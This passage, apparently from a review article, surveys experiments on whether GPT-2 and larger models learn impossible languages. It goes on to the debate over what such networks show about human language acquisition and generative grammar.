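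Tim Hunter argued in a 2025 article that Kallini and her co-authors do not compare impossible languages with ones based on phrases. In the control for the counting rules, for example, the marker comes directly after the verb, so a learner could also describe that rule by counting zero words. A better control would place the marker after the verb's object, however long the object is.

### Results from other languages and larger models

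Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, repeated the experiment in 12 languages. They trained three copies of GPT-2 on each language, using translations of the same sentences (about ten million words in English). In 11 languages, the real version had a lower average perplexity than every scrambled or reversed version throughout training. In Italian, swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens made no significant difference.

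When Yang and colleagues pooled the languages, perplexity no longer separated the ordinary languages from the scrambled ones. English with its tokens scrambled in groups of three had a lower perplexity than ordinary Russian, Turkish or Arabic. They also tested orders of determiner, number, adjective and noun that linguists have never found in any language. Perplexity did not distinguish these from the orders that do occur, but a separate test of generalisation did.

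Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, came to the opposite conclusion about single languages. They altered each of nine languages with six rules, giving 54 comparisons. GPT-2 learned the real language better than the altered one in 28 of them, one more than the 27 expected by chance. It learned the real version better than the one with neighbours swapped in eight languages, but better than the fully reversed one in only two. In most comparisons the two learning curves almost coincided.

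Ziv and colleagues divided text into whole words, whereas the other studies used tokens that can be parts of words. They also changed the training schedule and, judging by the computing time they report, appear to have trained only one network for each condition. They admit that such choices could have reversed their result, but argue that a useful measure of human-like preferences should not be so fragile. This is a fair criticism of the method, but it applies equally to their own finding.

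The results are still unsettled, for example on reversal. In *Mission*, reversal made learning slightly harder, but in Ziv's study it often made learning easier. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a final loss of 1.81 for reversed text and 0.83 for ordinary text. That difference is far larger than in the other studies, but it comes from a single training run on each kind of text.

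All these experiments used small versions of GPT-2, a 2019 design. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, tested models with up to 14 billion weights and concluded that large models master impossible languages. The table shows how much worse two models did on each altered language than on its control. The last two columns give the same results as surprisal, the logarithm of perplexity.

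| Language | Perplexity, GPT-2 | Perplexity, Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | Surprisal, GPT-2 | Surprisal, Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | +84% | +39% | +19% | +37% |
| Fixed shuffle | +58% | +17% | +15% | +17% |
| Odd-even | +30% | +10% | +8% | +11% |
| Partial reversal | +10% | +3% | +3% | +3% |
| Counting words | +33% | +1% | +9% | +1% |

The larger model's disadvantage is smaller in every row when measured in perplexity, but as a share of surprisal it shrinks only for the counting rule. The claim of mastery is therefore too strong for the shuffled languages, though the larger model had almost no disadvantage on the counting rule.

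Size may not be the reason, because Jia and colleagues started with large models that had already been trained on huge amounts of ordinary text and trained them further. An adult who picks up a word game based on English is in a similar position, and nobody would take that adult's success as evidence about how infants learn.

### How much easier a real language must be

The same results can support opposite conclusions. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that only a network's successes matter when it is tested on impossible languages, which people supposedly cannot learn. Every learner that does well on some data must do badly on other data, so it is no surprise that networks struggle with some languages. But if networks easily learn impossible languages, they lack something that people have.

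Bowers and Mitchell also object that the fixed shuffle amounts to a different random language for each sentence length. That is true, but it adds little complexity, since a list with one scrambled order for every length up to 50 tokens would take less than 600 bytes. Yang and her co-authors suggest a better explanation for why the shuffle is hard to learn. GPT-2 predicts from left to right without being given the sentence's length, so it cannot determine which order applies.

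In their reply to critics, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the 2024 study with Kallini, accuse Bowers and Mitchell of misdescribing it. They point out that every impossible language was harder for GPT-2 to learn than English, not just two. Bowers and Mitchell had written that GPT-2 learned the others "almost as easily", which is a reasonable description of small differences. But Futrell and Mahowald are right that the study attributed the differences to preferences built into the network and did not conclude that a learner needs no such preferences.

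Their stronger reply is that people might fail the same test, since the German speakers learned altered Italian about as well as real Italian. Bowers and Mitchell assume that people cannot learn such languages, but experiments have not established this. A network's success with a counting rule can show that it departs from generative theory, but not how far it departs from people until someone tests both on the same artificial languages.

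### The claim that language models refute Chomsky

Steven Piantadosi, who co-wrote the Bayesian program whose preferences McCoy and Griffiths gave to a network, took the opposite view from Moro and Bolhuis. He argued in 2023 that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. Futrell and Mahowald describe this position as holding that traditional theories of grammar were useless or even harmful in building the only machines that use language as people do, so linguists should rebuild their theories on neural networks.

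Kodner and colleagues replied the same year in *Why linguistics will thrive in the 21st century*. In their view, linguists may gain little from studying language models, just as ornithologists gain little from studying jet engines, even though birds and jets both fly.

Piantadosi's argument from engineering is weak against a theory of the mind, because generative linguists did not set out to build machines that talk. Engineers did use the theory where it suited their problem, and Futrell and Mahowald note that the design of modern programming languages relies on formal grammars. But what networks have learned supports Piantadosi's conclusion better. If a general learner can acquire rules based on phrases, nobody can argue that such learning is impossible without a built-in grammar. Children may still have one, but linguists now need direct evidence for it.

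Futrell and Mahowald think Piantadosi would discard too much. They borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which aliens predict human movements perfectly from atomic physics. The aliens can calculate that a clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop, but they do not know that a person wants coffee. They have missed a pattern that would make their predictions far simpler and apply to other people and other shops. Similarly, someone could trace every multiplication that leads a network to choose "are" over "is" and still miss that the verb agrees with its subject. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that grammatical structure is real even if no single component of a brain or a network corresponds to it.

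This defends grammar as a description, but it does not satisfy Everaert and his co-authors, who want to know why languages have the structures they do. Futrell and Mahowald suggest that how people use language may be part of the answer. Words that help to predict each other tend to be close together. English speakers say "big brown box" and not "brown big box", perhaps because boxes are so often brown. This tendency, called information locality, helps anyone interpreting or predicting speech one word at a time. GPT-2 also works one word at a time, which may be why it has trouble with shuffled text.

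Such an account could explain a preference shared by people and networks without assuming an innate grammar. So far it explains general tendencies in word order better than particular rules, such as the one that bars an ordinary gap from c-commanding a parasitic gap.

### The exchange in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Futrell and Mahowald's article in 2026 with about 25 commentaries and their response. Futrell and Mahowald say they take a middle position between Piantadosi and those who consider language models irrelevant. According to their response, Howitt and Lidz accuse them of offering a "measured middle ground" while siding "aggressively" with people who think the models make linguistic theory unnecessary. Howitt and Lidz also object that networks do not learn along the same path as children.

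Futrell and Mahowald reply that linguistic theory still gives the best account of which sentences people accept and how languages vary, and that their own experiments depend on it. They agree that the learning paths differ, but think that any system that learns a language can help show how such learning is possible.

The suspicion nonetheless has some basis, because Futrell and Mahowald's position is not neutral. They write that the models' success should raise confidence in the connectionist tradition and in theories that derive meaning from how people use words, but not, by itself, in generative grammar. They would change their minds if networks were found to have learned the structures that generative linguists propose, which they say would be a "striking victory" for that school.

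Resnik doubts that similar behaviour implies a similar mechanism. Using Marr's three levels, he argues that a network may do the same task as a person without using the same procedures, and that its physical workings obviously differ from a brain's. He imagines aliens who learn to write human language by reading everything ever published, and says nobody would have reason to expect their brains to work like ours. Similarly, sharks and dolphins both catch prey they cannot see, but sharks sense electric fields while dolphins use echoes.

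Futrell and Mahowald expect more similarity because language is a hard problem. Many procedures will sort a list of numbers, but a problem with many competing demands may have only a few good solutions. They cite a precedent from vision, AlexNet, a network that engineers built to label photographs. Neuroscientists later found that its early layers detected edges, as the early stages of the visual system do, and that its later layers resembled later stages in primate brains.

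Resnik answers that language, unlike vision, consists of very distinct subproblems, which separate systems might solve in different ways. Futrell and Mahowald dispute this, citing experiments in which people use grammar, meaning and context together from the start. They add that if sharks with easily examined brains became available, dolphin researchers would learn a great deal from them, including how the two animals differ.

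This is a good reason to study networks but not a reason to assume that they work as people do. Resnik's objection stands until researchers find a mechanism in a network and then confirm it in people.

### Four uses of a network in linguistics

Much of the disagreement comes from not distinguishing between different uses of a network. The least demanding use is as an engineering tool. Psychologists use language models to estimate how predictable each word in a text is, then test whether people take longer to read the less predictable ones. The estimates must be accurate, but the network does not need to contain a grammar or resemble a human reader. Nair and Phillips, two other commentators, welcome this use but deny that it reveals the steps people take to understand a sentence.

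Researchers can also use a network to prove that a pattern is learnable. To do so, they must know what text the network learned from, make sure they did not build the pattern into its design, and rule out shortcuts such as the common word pairs that misled Reali and Christiansen. If the claim is about children, the text must also be comparable to what a child hears. One clear success is enough, even if the network does not work like a brain. A failure proves much less, because another network might succeed.

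To be a source of hypotheses, a network has to be open to inspection and behave in ways that suggest something researchers can test in people. The network can be useful even if the hypothesis turns out to be false. Futrell and Mahowald cite work that used the way networks represent sentences to make new and correct predictions about human performance. Few of the critics' objections apply to this use, since even a network that learns in an unfamiliar way can suggest an idea worth testing.

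Using a network as a model of the mind requires far more. The network should learn from experience similar to people's, make similar mistakes at similar stages, and find the same languages easy and hard. Its internal steps should also correspond to those in people, at least at Marr's algorithmic level. No network has met all these conditions. Even if one did, Everaert's question would remain open until researchers could say which of the network's properties make it learn these rules and not others.
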